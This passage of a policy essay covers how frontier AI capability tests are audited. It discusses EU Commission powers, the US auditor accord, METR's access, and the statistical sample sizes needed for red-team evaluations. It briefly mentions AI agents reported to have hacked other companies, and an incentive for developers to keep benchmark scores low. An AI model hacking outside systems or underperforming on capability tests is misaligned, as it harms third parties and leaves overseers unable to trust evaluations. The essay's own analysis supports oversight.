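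These powers resemble the unannounced repeat measurements in Gujarat, but the colleges there repeated a random 20 percent of readings, while the Commission needs one of the two legal grounds for each evaluation. The ground of investigating EU-wide risks may be broad enough to cover a program of random checks, but the article does not require such a program.

When it appoints outside experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence but could count against the most experienced experts, such as METR and SecureBio, which both work with Anthropic. The regulation's articles on access and experts leave the design of the tests to the Commission and set no minimum sample size or confidence level.

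Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission could open probes of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 over AI agents that hacked other companies, with possible fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. The first investigations may therefore not concern capability thresholds.

### American companies promise outside auditors

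In the United States, the commitments are voluntary. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers as internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board.

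Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

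Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. Those controls include monitoring a model's capabilities, so an auditor could examine the capability tests closely, or could just confirm that the company ran its 20-task test as planned without asking whether 20 tasks were enough. The published commitments set no sample size, level of elicitation or margin for judging whether a test is adequate. The internal standards due in January could set them, but the companies will write those standards.

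Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. An evaluator with that access can see tests that the company ran but did not report, so it partly substitutes for a register.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and no payment that depends on their findings. It also says AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them. These conditions would remove the crudest conflicts of interest, but a company could still choose not to invite an evaluator back after an unwelcome report. In Gujarat, random assignment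 and a central fund took that choice away from the plants. The six companies could copy this by paying into a common fund that assigned the auditors.

### Should numerical standards wait?

One objection to strict minimum standards is that the science of AI evaluation is too young. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. If a regulator required a specific method now, that method could remain the legal reference after it became outdated, as manual methods did in chimney monitoring.

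This is a good argument against mandating a particular test, but a weaker one against requiring developers to report what their tests could have detected, because the sample-size formula does not depend on which tasks or prompts are best. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also says that current methods lack standardization, repeatability and precision, and that better methods would reduce the need for large safety margins. A rule with a large default margin would therefore reward developers for improving the science instead of waiting for it.

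Regulators can also revise the numerical minimums. In a statement accompanying Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommend regular updates, for example every two years, with guidance from the AI Office in between. Two years is a long time in this field, so the minimums would fit better in the guidance than in the Code.

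Cost is a stronger objection, especially for small developers. A company with a few dozen employees could hardly spend $844,000 on one test of one capability. Trials with people also take longer. Vaccaro and colleagues want such trials to have 95 percent power, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. For the earlier example of a model that adds 15 points to people's scores, that would require nearly 50 people in each group. They warn that repeating full trials too often could bring evaluation to a halt, and suggest predicting new models' results from cheaper benchmark scores and using trials as spot checks. That would save time but give developers another reason to keep benchmark scores low.

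For automated tests, the burden on small companies would often be lighter than it seems. Testing a model with a true success rate of 20 percent takes only 23 tasks, and a public institute could write the tasks once for everyone. If 15 companies split the cost of the 211 tasks, each would pay about $56,000. The Code already lets small companies submit less detailed reports, and its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to follow the strictest rules. They also warn that the law's threshold for computing power used in training could soon cover hundreds of models. If the Commission doesn't raise the threshold, the cost objection will become much more serious.

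The remaining worry is false precision, because a standard of 211 tasks could make a result look rigorous when the tasks were irrelevant or the elicitation was poor. For rare events, the number of tasks needed may be impractical. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two models, one producing harmful answers half as often as the other. If the worse model does so once in 100 prompts, 458 prompts without a harmful answer raise the odds that the tested model is the safer one by a factor of ten. If it does so once in 100,000 prompts, the same increase takes about 460,000. Kaur concludes that developers should look for other kinds of evidence about such rare harms instead of building larger benchmarks.

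But a developer can use the same calculation to work out in advance which claims its test can support. If the rules leave the number out, the evidence is no better, and the developer decides what is "large enough", often without telling anyone. Kaur compares this with early drug trials, in which regulators took the absence of observed harm in small samples as evidence of safety. Disasters such as thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, led to requirements for adequate statistical power and advance registration. Kaur argues that introducing similar rules for AI before a disaster would be cheaper than waiting for one.

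A standard would still have to reward good attacks as well as large samples. In one of Kaur's examples, an expert team would succeed nine times in ten against a dangerous model and one time in ten against a safe one. If the dangerous model gives a harmful answer to one in 1,000 prompts on a fixed list, and the safe one half as often, a single failed attempt by that team is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers. A regulator that counted only prompts would push developers toward long prompt lists rather than expert attacks.
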